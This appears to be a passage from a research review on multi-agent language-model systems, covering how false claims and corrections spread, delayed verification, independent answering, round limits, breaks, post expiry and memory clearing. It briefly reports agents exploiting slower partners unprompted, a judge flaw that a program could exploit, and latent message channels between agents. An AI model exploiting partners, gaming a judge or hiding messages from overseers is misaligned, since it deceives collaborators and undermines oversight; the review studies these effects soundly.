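The strength of the verifier's correction must stay below 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two, 0.445 for three and 0.285 for five, so a slower verifier has to correct more weakly. If the agents' messages to one another are delayed as long as the verifier's corrections, the sum of the two influences' strengths must stay below the same limit.

Beliefs can settle and still be wrong. If faulty agents keep pulling beliefs away from the truth, the errors settle at (L + κI)⁻¹g. In this model, the delay affects whether beliefs settle but not how close to the truth they end up, which depends partly on the strength of the correction.

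### Where to put correctors

Itkin also proposes a rule for placing a limited number of correctors. The rule uses coherence, a measure of how strongly random disturbances move the group's beliefs; lower values are better. It places correctors one at a time, each where it lowers coherence most, and recalculates after each placement. This always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible reduction. Each extra corrector tends to add less, so a well-connected agent may be a poor choice if a corrector already influences its neighbours.

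In an example with 15 agents in three tightly connected groups of five, placing eight correctors by this rule lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. This was only slightly better than random placement, which lowered it to 2.5. Choosing the agents with the most connections lowered it to 2.9. In another example, the placement with better coherence left a larger average squared error. Itkin did not test the rule on language-model agents.

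### Does late checking mislead language models?

Itkin tested the effect of delay on language models in two ways. In the first, a program calculated a correction to agents' numerical estimates, and the agents had instructions to follow it. When the correction was five rounds out of date, estimates swung clearly above and below the true value in 58 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 4% when it was current. Agents can therefore carry a delayed correction into their answers, but the swings came from a rule that the program imposed, and an ordinary fact-checker may not follow such a rule.

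The second experiment was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions while four fixed peers kept giving wrong answers. A verifier, another copy of the same model with access to evidence, commented on either the agents' current answers or their answers from five rounds earlier. In the second half of each run, the agents were right 59.8% of the time with immediate checking and 61.2% with delayed checking on one set of questions, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other. Both differences could be due to chance.

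Late checking therefore did no measurable harm to accuracy. But the verifier repeated its corrections in every round, and these figures exclude the first half of the run, when a delay would presumably matter most. An agent that had to act in round 3 could still have been less accurate because of the delay.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), the study's first version, concluded that checking factual answers against evidence eliminates the instability, on the grounds that an answer cannot overshoot the truth once it is correct. Itkin's revision narrows this conclusion because a constant source of error can keep pulling agents away from the truth and restart the cycle.

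### When wrong ideas die out

In some tasks, corrections can overtake errors even when the errors multiply. Zheng and colleagues studied searches in which each surviving wrong hypothesis produces several new ones per round. If *A* is the number of wrong hypotheses across all agents, it changes roughly as

A(t+1) ≈ b(1 − m q_t)^d × (A(t) − mN)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *m* the number of tests each runs per round, *b* the number of new hypotheses from each survivor, and *d* the number of neighbours whose results each agent receives. *q_t* is the chance that one reported result eliminates a given wrong hypothesis.

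In the researchers' simplest task, *b* is 2, *m* is 1 and there are 16 possible settings. A hypothesis in round *t* contains *t* of those settings, so *q_t* is about t/16. Without communication, agents eliminate only a few wrong hypotheses themselves, so the number roughly doubles each round, as the number of agents holding the false claim did in the first example. With eight neighbours, the number of wrong hypotheses is multiplied by about 1.19 in the first round, 0.69 in the second and 0.38 in the third. After three rounds, there are fewer than a third as many as at the start, instead of roughly eight times as many. Once there are no wrong hypotheses left, none can reappear. Physicists call this an absorbing state.

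Corrections spread faster than misleading content here because ruling out one setting eliminates every hypothesis that contains it, including those that agents would have formed later. As hypotheses grow to include more settings, each result eliminates a larger share of the hypotheses. In searches where a failed test rules out only its own branch, results become less useful to other agents as the search goes deeper, and each agent needs more neighbours.

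The conditions were also favourable because every test result was true, no agent argued for a failed hypothesis, and a wrong guess did no harm before someone ruled it out. Even then, language-model agents that chose what to report generally needed more neighbours.

### When the claim holds

Whether misleading content outruns its correction depends on which of the four meanings is at issue.

| Meaning | Holds when | Fails when |
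|---|---|---|
| It starts first | Agents act, leave or copy the claim before the correction appears | Agents are still reading and have not yet acted |
| It reaches more agents | Messages pass from agent to agent, or the correction starts with an agent that few others read | Every agent receives the correction directly |
| Agents accept it more readily | It looks newer than the truth, or readers have nothing to compare it with | Readers can judge the answer themselves, or the correction carries a checked result |
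| It lasts longer | Supporting posts stay easy to find and no correction names the claim | Agents share checked results and discard every idea that those results rule out |

The evidence that misleading content persists is the strongest, though it comes mainly from small models and invented claims. Results conflict on whether agents prefer falsehoods, so the evidence for that claim is the weakest. None of these experiments released the same one-time correction at several different points in a task, so the harm from each round of delay is still unknown for language-model agents.

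## Does starting communication later protect a group from error?

Once agents have read an error, a correction has to change their minds. A designer can try to prevent the error from spreading by opening the channel late, so that each agent reaches its own answer before reading anyone else's. One agent's error then cannot shape every answer, and the group has several pieces of evidence to compare when communication starts.

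### Five answers or one

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all five answer before the channel opens, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(5−k), for k = 3, 4, 5

= 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and answer independently before communicating, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they can communicate from the start and four of them copy the first to post, the group is right only as often as that first agent, or 70% of the time.

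Separate answers help when the first agent is wrong. A group that copies it is then always wrong, but a majority of separate answers is still right 65% of the time. When the first agent is right, separate answers do slightly worse than copying, because the other four outvote it in 8% of cases.

Even partial copying removes most of the benefit of working separately. If each of the other four agents copies the first answer half the time and works alone otherwise, the majority is right 73% of the time.

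Working separately does not protect a group from a mistake that most agents would make anyway. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five agents working separately is right 32% of the time, so the group would do better to copy any one agent.

### Why copies of one model gain less

Copies of one model often make the same mistake without communicating. To see the effect, suppose that on a fraction *c* of questions all the agents would give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest their mistakes are unrelated. Then

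P(group right) = c × 0.7 + (1 − c) × P(majority right)

| Questions on which all agents answer alike | 5 agents | 11 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| A quarter | 80% | 87% | 92% |
| Half | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the agents all give the same answer on half the questions, working separately raises the accuracy of a group of five by 7 percentage points instead of 14, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 85%.

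Some models give almost the same answer every time they are run. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave three models the problem of finding a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. GPT-4o proposed the same constant function in all five runs, so five separate copies of it would have produced only one idea, no matter how late they started communicating.

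Using different models can help, but not on every task. Across three tasks, Ann and colleagues found that teams of three different models scored 0.19 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than teams made up of copies of one model. Most of that advantage came from the overlap problem, where GPT-4o's constant happened to score best. Without that task, the advantage fell to 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance.

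### Zollman's doctors

The idea that a group can benefit from communicating less is older than language-model agents. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) used computer simulations to study how scientists should share experimental results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

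The old drug works 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors give whichever drug they favour to *n* patients, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. If the new drug cures *k* of *n* patients, the odds that it is better are multiplied by

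((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n)

Only patients who receive the new drug provide information about it. If an unlucky batch of results leads every doctor to return to the old drug, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. One such batch can mislead everyone at once if all the doctors see all the results, but if each hears from only a few colleagues, some are likely to keep testing the new drug. Their later results can then lead the others to use it again.

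In Zollman's simulations, groups of doctors with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better drug but took longer. Sharing does harm here by changing which evidence the group collects next. This differs from double counting, because every result is genuine and the doctors weigh it correctly.

Zollman set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, which makes it very hard to tell from the old one. It cures fewer than half the patients in 46% of 1,000-patient batches, so misleading batches are almost as common as accurate ones. At a success rate of 55%, fewer than one batch in 1,000 would be misleading.

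This is why the result depends on the model's settings. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with success rates from 50.1% to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 patients and groups of 4 to 100 doctors, running each combination at least 10,000 times. Fewer connections made groups noticeably more reliable only when there were few doctors, small batches and almost no difference between the drugs, and in other cases they only slowed learning.

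*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* later generalized the idea, arguing that many methods improve group decisions by keeping different solutions under consideration for a while, for instance by slowing their spread. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same methods can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that is already successful.

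Zollman and Rosenstock both varied the number of connections, not when communication began. A later start would also isolate doctors for a while, but those who initially favoured the old drug would learn nothing about the new one during that time. For agents, the model suggests that a period without communication is most useful when evidence is weak and each agent investigates during that period.

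### When the first critique makes a solution worse

Tests on language models give some support for having agents work separately, but none isolates the effect of when they do so. According to the conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax*, the first round of interaction makes solutions to open-ended tasks worse 57% of the time, and letting agents work independently first can reduce the problem.

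The full paper shows that the figure comes from only 30 runs on two mathematical optimisation tasks, each with an exact scoring program. One agent proposed a solution, a second reviewed it and a third revised it, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first revision lowered the score in 17 of the 30 runs. The first agent had finished its solution before anyone commented on it, so the result is evidence against critique on these tasks whether it comes early or late. A system with a scoring program could keep the original whenever the revision scored lower.

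Critique helped on two other tasks, where a solution had to obey a strict rule, such as keeping a set of items under a weight limit. The first revision never made a solution worse in 30 runs, and the process produced valid solutions in 47% of runs on one task and 73% on the other. Taking the best of eight separate attempts produced no valid solutions.

Ann and colleagues also compared agents working separately with agents collaborating in several ways, using either copies of one model or a mixture of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average change in score (on a scale from 0 to 1) over eight tasks.

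| How agents interacted | Copies of one model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solved, one reviewed, one revised | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Two exchanged critiques, then another merged their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Three proposed separately, then another combined the proposals | +0.012 | +0.016 |

The method in the last row is the closest to late onset, because no agent reads another's work until all the proposals are finished. It was the only one of these methods whose performance did not fall with mixed teams. But the gain was tiny, and the agent that combined the proposals contributed little. On five of seven tasks, it copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. In a separate test, choosing the proposal with the highest score worked about as well. On average, none of the methods beat the best single-agent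 approach.

Ann and colleagues attribute the losses to convergence, meaning that agents drop their different approaches as soon as they read one another's complete solutions. Their measurements only partly support this. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 for separate proposals to 0.229 after the combining step, but it was still 0.312 among debating agents. Reading full solutions may still have lowered scores in mixed teams, but these distances don't show that the debaters' solutions became more alike.

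### Keeping answers apart until the end

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, built a system in which agents never read one another's answers. Three agents answer separately, software groups matching answers together, and a final agent, the coordinator, receives a short summary of which answers have the most support. The support for an answer is

support = R × Σ α_i × ρ_i × δ_i × (0.5 + c_i)

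where the sum covers the agents that gave it. For each agent, α is its accuracy on earlier questions, c is its stated confidence, ρ lowers the weight of badly formatted answers, and δ lowers the weight of agents that tend to make the same mistakes. R is how often this particular combination of agents has been right when they agreed.

The discount for similar agents addresses the problem of correlated errors directly. Li and colleagues propose estimating it for a pair as

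(accuracy when both agree − accuracy of the better agent) / (1 − accuracy of the better agent)

If the better agent is right 70% of the time and the pair is right 76% of the time when they agree, the discount is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. Their agreement then adds much less support than agreement between two agents with unrelated errors.

The table compares DarkForest with a majority vote over separate answers and with debate. It gives the percentage correct.

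| Test | Separate answers and a vote | Debate | DarkForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0 | 55.9 | 58.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 40.4 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | 65.0 | 57.6 | 68.0 |
| Financial reasoning (FinQA) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Taking a simple vote on separate answers beat debate on five of the six tests. Debaters also start from their own answers, so delaying communication did not protect them once the debate began. Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams also lost accuracy in debate after every agent had first answered alone. A designer who delays communication therefore needs to save the first answers and use them in the final decision, because agents may discard them as soon as they start talking.

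DarkForest did better than the simple vote on every test except GPQA, but late communication may not be the reason. When Li and colleagues removed the coordinator and took the answer with the most support, accuracy stayed at 76.8% in mathematics and fell only from 68.0% to 67.2% in legal reasoning. Most of the advantage on these two tests came from the separate answers and how the software weighted them. Setting the weights requires earlier questions with known answers, which a team working on a new problem may not have. All the agents used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gap between voting and debate may differ for current models.

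### Writing ideas down before discussing them

People have used a similar approach, the Nominal Group Technique, in meetings for decades. Participants write down their ideas privately before discussing them, so that the first speaker does not set the direction for everyone else. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried this technique with agents that wrote research proposals on 20 topics, and compared it with ordinary discussion and with a version in which agents split into subgroups.

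The groups that began by writing privately started with the most varied ideas. The subgroups became more varied midway through the discussion and had the most substantial disagreements in its second half. In a long discussion, an initial period of private writing may therefore be less useful than separating agents again later.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding agents brought in few new ideas. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set contains and matched human experts' judgments in 87% of comparisons. The score per agent was 1.03 with three agents and 0.47 with seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. These agents talked to one another, so the overlap could come from discussion as well as from their shared model. GPT-5.1 agents tended to stay within a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement tested, which suggests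 that a closed period cannot create variety the model lacks.

Variety also differs from accuracy. Research proposals have no correct answer, and a language model judged their quality. Chen and colleagues note that low variety is appropriate for questions with one right answer, such as many in physics. Private writing helps with those questions only if an agent produces a correct answer that discussion would have suppressed and the group then recognises it.

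### What waiting can cost

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the best time to communicate depends on the task. Its agents used diffusion language models, which start with masked text and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The agents exchanged lists of numbers taken from the model's internal state, through a channel the researchers had trained for each task.

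In the first task, each of two agents had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question and could interpret it without help. In the second task, one agent knew which of ten table entries it needed, but only the other agent had the table. The first agent had to request the entry, and the second had to look it up and reply.

| Communication | Science questions answered correctly | Table entries found |
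|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 9.8% |
| Repeated exchanges | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| One exchange just before the answer | 87.8% | 10.8% |
| Repeated exchanges, with messages from other examples | 46.8% | 0.0% |

On the science questions, agents that communicated once, late in the task, scored 7 points higher than agents that communicated four times. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that the earlier messages contained half-formed conclusions that disrupted the other agent's work. On the table task, waiting removed almost all the benefit of communication, because the second agent did not know which entry to look up until it was too late.

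Both results have limits. On the science questions, the agents that communicated late also exchanged fewer messages. The researchers did not test a single early exchange, so having fewer messages might have helped regardless of timing. The failure on the table task depended on a narrow channel. On an ordinary text board, the second agent could have posted all ten entries in one late message. It could not do this with a database of a million entries, so the first agent would again have to ask early.

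The bottom row shows that the agent scored 26 points lower on the science questions when it received wrong messages than when it received none. The experiment did not include wrong messages in the late condition, so it does not show whether waiting would have made the agent any better at rejecting them.

Private work also offers little protection when agents cannot reach an answer by themselves. In the stories about moved objects that Yan and colleagues used, most agents had no answer of their own when they first read the liar's report.

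In some searches, delaying communication lets errors multiply. In the simplest task that Zheng and colleagues studied, the number of wrong hypotheses roughly doubles each round without communication. If the channel opened after five rounds, agents would have up to 32 times as many to eliminate.

Agents that start communicating later also lose the chance to divide up the work. If Eichhorn and colleagues had opened their board only after each agent had used up its measurements, the Gemini 4 Argon agents could have pooled their data but not planned together which data to collect.

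### What the tests measured

| Study | Outcome | What changed besides the start of communication |
|---|---|---|
| Zollman; Rosenstock and colleagues | Whether simulated researchers chose the better option | Start not varied; only the number of connections |
| Ann and colleagues | Solution scores, validity and variety | What agents read and how they combined solutions |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy and computing cost | How software weighted the answers |
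| Chen and colleagues | Variety of ideas and quality as judged by a model | The rest of the discussion procedure |
| Gazzaev and colleagues | Accuracy | The number of exchanges |

None of these studies measured safety. Zhu's experiment did, but the delayed recommendation arrived after the agent had taken its only action. It is therefore still unknown whether starting communication later reduces unsafe behaviour in agents that take many actions.

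A late start could improve accuracy while making some actions less safe. An agent working alone might act without learning that another agent had found that an approval was missing. Agents may therefore need to start sharing warnings earlier than opinions. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity in group foraging* (Li, Rahimian and Fang, 2025) offers a loose parallel. In its simulations, the best distance over which foragers shared signals grew as hazards became more harmful. The study varied how far signals travelled, not when sharing began.

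### A rule for choosing onset

The evidence favours starting communication according to what each agent needs for its next step, rather than at a fixed time. If every agent can reach an answer alone, communication should start once all of them have saved their answers and the evidence for them. If an agent needs something that only another agent has, the two should be able to communicate before that step. In either case, an agent must have the information it needs to act safely before it acts.

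In the duplicate-records example, each of the five agents has the whole file, so the board should open after all five have submitted a count. If the designer had split the file into five parts, an agent could not tell whether a record in its part also appeared in another. The agents would have to exchange records from the start, but they could still keep their totals private until every agent had one. A designer can therefore allow requests and raw data early while holding back conclusions.

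Plans for dividing the work are also best shared at the start, since they are of little use afterwards. Results that a reliable verifier has confirmed are also best shared early when other agents can build on them. In a study by Park and colleagues, teams of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had an open channel throughout the 96 hours they spent trying to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution, and the team also beat agents working alone. If its agents had been kept apart until each had finished, they could not have built on each other's verified improvements.

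If the channel opens only after every agent has finished, one stalled agent can keep it closed indefinitely. A deadline solves this, but a late agent will then read the others' answers before it has its own, so the software should mark its answer as not independent. Delay can also change how agents treat one another when their interests conflict. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, simulated a game in which each agent can gain by cooperating less than its partner. They found that as delays grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being instructed to. The experiment delayed individual messages rather than the opening of a channel, and agents with a common goal would have less to gain from such behaviour.

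## Does limiting how long sharing lasts contain the damage?

A late start can protect agents' first answers, but it doesn't limit the damage from an error posted after the channel opens. To do that, a designer can allow fewer rounds, put breaks between periods of sharing, delete messages after a while, clear agents' memories, or let agents send only what is new. The evidence for all of these is indirect, because the experiments measured how much agents agreed or how well they solved a problem. None planted a false message and varied how long agents could read it.

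### Fewer rounds

Closing a channel after fewer rounds gives agents fewer chances to copy one another, but how much this helps depends on how many peers each agent reads per round. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a rule for this. Suppose an agent with a minority answer switches with probability α each time it reads a peer that holds the most common answer. If it reads *k* peers per round for τ rounds, then

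disagreement left ≈ starting disagreement × (1 − α)^(kτ)

For a given α, the share of disagreement that remains depends only on the number of peers each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. If α is 0.1, ten agents that all read one another for one round (9 × 1) keep 39% of their starting disagreement. They keep the same amount if each reads three peers for three rounds (3 × 3), but only 6% if each reads all nine for three rounds (9 × 3). Halving the number of rounds while doubling the number of peers therefore preserves no more disagreement. The rule assumes that most agents already agree, that the most common answer stays the same and that agents never abandon it.

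Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the rule on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all answers match. On mathematics problems, groups of ten reached 0.48 to 0.54 when the product of peers and rounds was 2, and 0.66 to 0.69 when it was 12, whether agents read two peers for six rounds or four peers for three. On multiple-choice questions, agreement did not rise with the product, but it had little room to rise because the agents already agreed almost completely (about 0.97) before they read anything. The support for the rule therefore comes mainly from one small model on mathematics problems.

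A group can lose much of its variety in two rounds of sharing. In the same study, 30 agents solved mathematics problems alone and then revised their answers twice, reading all the others' answers each time. They ended with about as much variety as 1.8 independent answers, compared with about 6 for agents that revised without reading anyone else's. A single round of reading would still have exposed each agent to the answers of 29 peers. Mixing three families of models raised the limit for debating groups from about 1.8 independent answers to 2.9.

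Fewer rounds would also prevent some useful changes of mind, because agents with wrong answers adopted right ones more readily than agents with right answers adopted wrong ones. But agents may be able to correct their answers without one another. On the mathematics problems, where accuracy started at about 10%, it rose by 18.2 percentage points when agents revised alone and by 16.4 when they debated. A designer can cut the rounds in which agents read one another's work and keep those in which they check their own.

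### Breaks between periods of sharing

A channel can also close and reopen. The main experiment on this, reported in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), used people. Each group of three received a map of 25 cities, and each person tried to find the shortest route through all of them. Everyone had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and could see the length of their previous route. In some groups, members also saw one another's routes every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never.

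| When people saw the others' routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with breaks in contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact. They also found it more often than people working separately, but that difference could be due to chance. Their average route was better than that of people working separately and matched that of groups in constant contact.

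The reason is that breaks made people who were already close to the shortest route more likely to improve. After two rounds apart, the other two routes were more likely to contain correct stretches that the leader's route lacked, so even the leader could learn from them. With constant contact, people were close to the shortest route, with nobody in the group having found it yet, in 18.5% of rounds, but they improved their route in only 2.9% of those. With breaks, they were this close in 10.6% of rounds and improved in 8.9% of those. Overall, such improvements occurred in about 0.5% of all rounds with constant contact and 0.9% with breaks.

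The advantage disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. Groups then found the shortest route in 39.1% of trials with constant contact, 39.3% with breaks and 38.1% with no contact. People used the breaks to adjust routes they already had and tried fewer new ones. AI agents usually resemble these people more than those in the main experiment, because an agent's earlier attempts stay in its context. During a break, an agent can't read new posts, but it can keep working from the ones it has already read.

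Bernstein and colleagues do not expect breaks to help on tasks that need no exploration, or where a small change to a good solution can make it arbitrarily bad. In their experiment, each route came with its true length, so nobody could mislead the others about how good it was. The experiment shows that breaks can preserve variety, but it provides no direct evidence that they limit the spread of a false claim.

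Findings about people also may not apply to language models. In an earlier experiment, groups of 16 people searched a grid for the highest payoff and earned more when the links between them were shorter. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the game with agents based on gpt-oss-120b. The agents showed the same pattern only when told to choose their first location at random. Adding that one-sentence instruction raised payoffs by more than three times the difference between the best and worst arrangements of links. The experiment varied the links between agents, not breaks in sharing, but it suggests that time apart does little for agents that all start in the same place.

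Some systems that use language models already include breaks in sharing. In *Evo-B&B* (2026), which uses a language model to write rules for solving optimisation problems, populations of rules develop separately and exchange information at intervals. Each population receives ideas from successful rules that behave differently from its own, but not copies of those rules. This keeps the populations from becoming alike at every exchange. If a population makes no progress for a set number of rounds, the software resets it using rules from the others.

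### How many agents see a post before it expires

Suppose an agent reads the board in any given round with probability *p*, and each post expires after *L* rounds. The agent misses the post only if it fails to read in all *L* rounds, so

P(agent sees the post) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

| Rounds the post stays up | Agent reads in 20% of rounds | Agent reads in 50% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
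| 3 | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.9999% |

If agents read in a fifth of rounds, cutting a post's lifetime from twenty rounds to three reduces the share of agents that see it from 99% to 49%, but cutting it to ten has little effect. Expiry therefore helps only when posts disappear quickly compared with how often agents read. In a group chat that delivers every message to every member, agents read in every round (*p* = 1), so a post reaches everyone however soon it expires.

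The formula treats every round as a separate chance for an agent to read the post. Real agents may read in bursts, for instance when they start a task or get stuck. If many get stuck in the same round, most of them could read a post that is available only for that round.

### Why a correction should outlive the claim

Expiry removes true posts as well as false ones. Suppose a false claim appears in round 1 and its correction in round 4, and each agent reads the board in a fifth of rounds, as before. The table shows the formula's results for different lifetimes of the two posts.

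| Claim stays up for | Correction stays up for | Agents that see the claim | Agents that see the claim but never the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 3 rounds | 49% | 25% |
| 20 rounds | 20 rounds | 99% | 0.6% |
| 3 rounds | 20 rounds | 49% | 0.6% |
| 20 rounds | 3 rounds | 99% | 50% |

If every post expires after three rounds, half of the agents that see the claim never see the correction. If every post lasts twenty rounds, twice as many agents see the claim, but almost all of them later learn that it was wrong. Short lifetimes for all posts can therefore leave more agents with a lasting false belief than long ones. Giving claims a short lifetime and corrections a long one limits both how many agents see the claim and how many miss the correction. The correction has to restate the claim, because agents can't tell what "the count above is wrong" refers to once the count has disappeared.

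These figures assume that agents stay for the whole period. If agents act on the claim before round 4, only shortening the claim's lifetime helps, because fewer of them ever see it.

Database designers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989) studied databases copied across many sites, which pass updates to one another. If one site deletes an item, the others still have it and eventually send it back. Their solution is to replace the item with a "death certificate", a dated notice that spreads like any other update and removes old copies of the item at the sites it reaches (section *Deletion and Death Certificates*).

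The next part, *Dormant Death Certificates*, covers how long such a notice must last. Most sites can delete the notice once it is older than the time an update should need to reach every site, because by then there is probably no old copy of the item left anywhere. A few sites keep a dormant copy of the notice. If the old item turns up again, they reactivate the notice and send it to every site.

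On a channel for agents, a correction should likewise stay available for as long as the claim could return, which may be much longer than the original post lasted. A database can recognise an old item by its label, but an agent may have reworded the claim or built it into a plan, so the correction must also be recognisable as relevant to those versions.

When software sets message lifetimes by type, a correction can expire before the error it corrects. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model estimates how long each memory will stay useful, and simple keyword rules take over if the model is unavailable. The rules keep a memory for two hours if it contains words such as "today" or "session", 24 hours for "task" or "meeting", and ten days for "how to" or "steps". They treat anything else as a fact and keep it for about 45 days. Under these rules, the post "the file contains 46 duplicates"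 would last about 45 days, but the correction "I recounted today and found 40" would last two hours. Software that sets lifetimes needs a separate category for corrections.

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2025) proposes a similar exception, in which systems spread safety-critical updates, such as a warning that a building has collapsed, as aggressively as possible while limiting routine ones, such as battery levels. This is part of a research agenda, not an experimental finding. It also depends on something recognising which updates are critical, and an agent convinced by a false alarm would presumably mark it as critical.

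### Copies that expiry does not reach

An expired post stays in the context of every agent that read it, along with any conclusions those agents drew from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-term memory in agents, calls this an acute open problem. If someone withdraws a contribution to a shared memory, the deletion has to reach every copy derived from it in every agent that read it, and researchers rarely test whether it does. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) notes that even when one model works alone, the withdrawn evidence and the model's earlier answer are still in the conversation when it answers again.

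*PACMI* tries to reach these copies by recording which memories depend on which. When new evidence replaces a memory, the software follows the links from that memory and changes the status of everything derived from it. Before the agent answers, the software also checks whether the question relies on something outdated. It keeps the old memories because they can still be useful as a record of the past. But this only works where the software recorded the links, and there may be no link to follow if an agent absorbed a claim from a board into its reasoning.

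Limiting what agents read from one another also does not stop falsehoods that reach them from elsewhere. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) stopped agents from reading a shared memory while still recording what they contributed. In one model family, the average number of entries agents proposed per test fell from 8.3 to 2.2. But the number of false entries saved fell only from 28 to 27, because the falsehoods came from the information each agent received separately. Reading the shared memory had mainly led agents to agree with falsehoods already in it.

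### Clearing every agent's memory

Clearing agents' contexts together with the channel also removes the private copies. Tan, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), using tasks in which agents repeatedly improve a program and a judge scores each version. Teams of four agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could read one another's programs and scores but not send messages. Three times per run, the software discarded every agent's context and every stored program except the team's best, and the agents started again from that program.

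On all four tasks, these teams beat both a single agent and four separate agents with the same budget. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of clearing from the effect of communicating, so Tan and colleagues also tested groups that had stopped making progress on a programming-contest puzzle. They continued each group in two ways, once with every agent's full history and once after a clearing, and each time every agent made 30 more attempts.

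| Group | Gain with full history | Gain after clearing | Cost with full history | Cost after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Clearing helped all three groups on average, and it cost less because the models had shorter contexts to process. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only three repeats of each condition and the cleared team's gains varied widely (a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points).

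As their histories grew, agents made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. Over the first ten attempts after the split, agents in the cleared teams typically changed 40 lines at a time, while those that kept their histories changed 6. Some agents also became convinced that no progress was possible. One, working alone to make a piece of low-level code run in fewer clock cycles, wrote that it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, and it ended 164 of its remaining 201 turns the same way. It later got down to 1,644 cycles, and a team whose memory was cleared reached 1,077. The agent had misled itself, and it could reread its false conclusion on every later turn because the conclusion stayed in its context.

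Sharing still helped after a clearing. In one run on the same code, a team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the clearing, one agent tried a much larger change that first slowed the code to 1,409 cycles and then only matched the old result. The agent then borrowed a simplification from another agent's program and reached 1,136 cycles.

The study measured progress but did not measure safety. Clearing worked because the judge could identify the best program, which already contained most of what the agents had learned. A flawed judge might give its highest score to a program that exploits the flaw. Clearing would then keep that program and delete the notes that could reveal the problem, along with any warnings from other agents. On tasks without a reliable score, the software would have no comparable way to decide what to keep.

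Clearing must also cover the agents' contexts and the channel at the same time. In July, resets removed some agents' recent memories but left the board in place, so those agents could reread their old messages. Tan and colleagues cleared both at once. They did not compare intervals between clearings, and they list when to forget as a question for further work.

### Sending only what is new

Gating restricts what agents send, whereas all the limits so far restrict when they can read or what they retain. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested a gate on four simulated agents that searched a grid of 2,500 cells for a target. This is a different study from the debate experiment with the same main title. Its agents were simple programs that updated probabilities, not language models.

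Each agent started in a corner, could see a square of 25 cells around itself and moved one cell per step towards the place where the target was most likely to be, by its own estimate. A run succeeded if enough agents (two, three or four, depending on the condition) reached the target within 200 steps. One agent could cover at most about 40% of the grid in that time, so agents that searched the same area wasted much of the team's effort.

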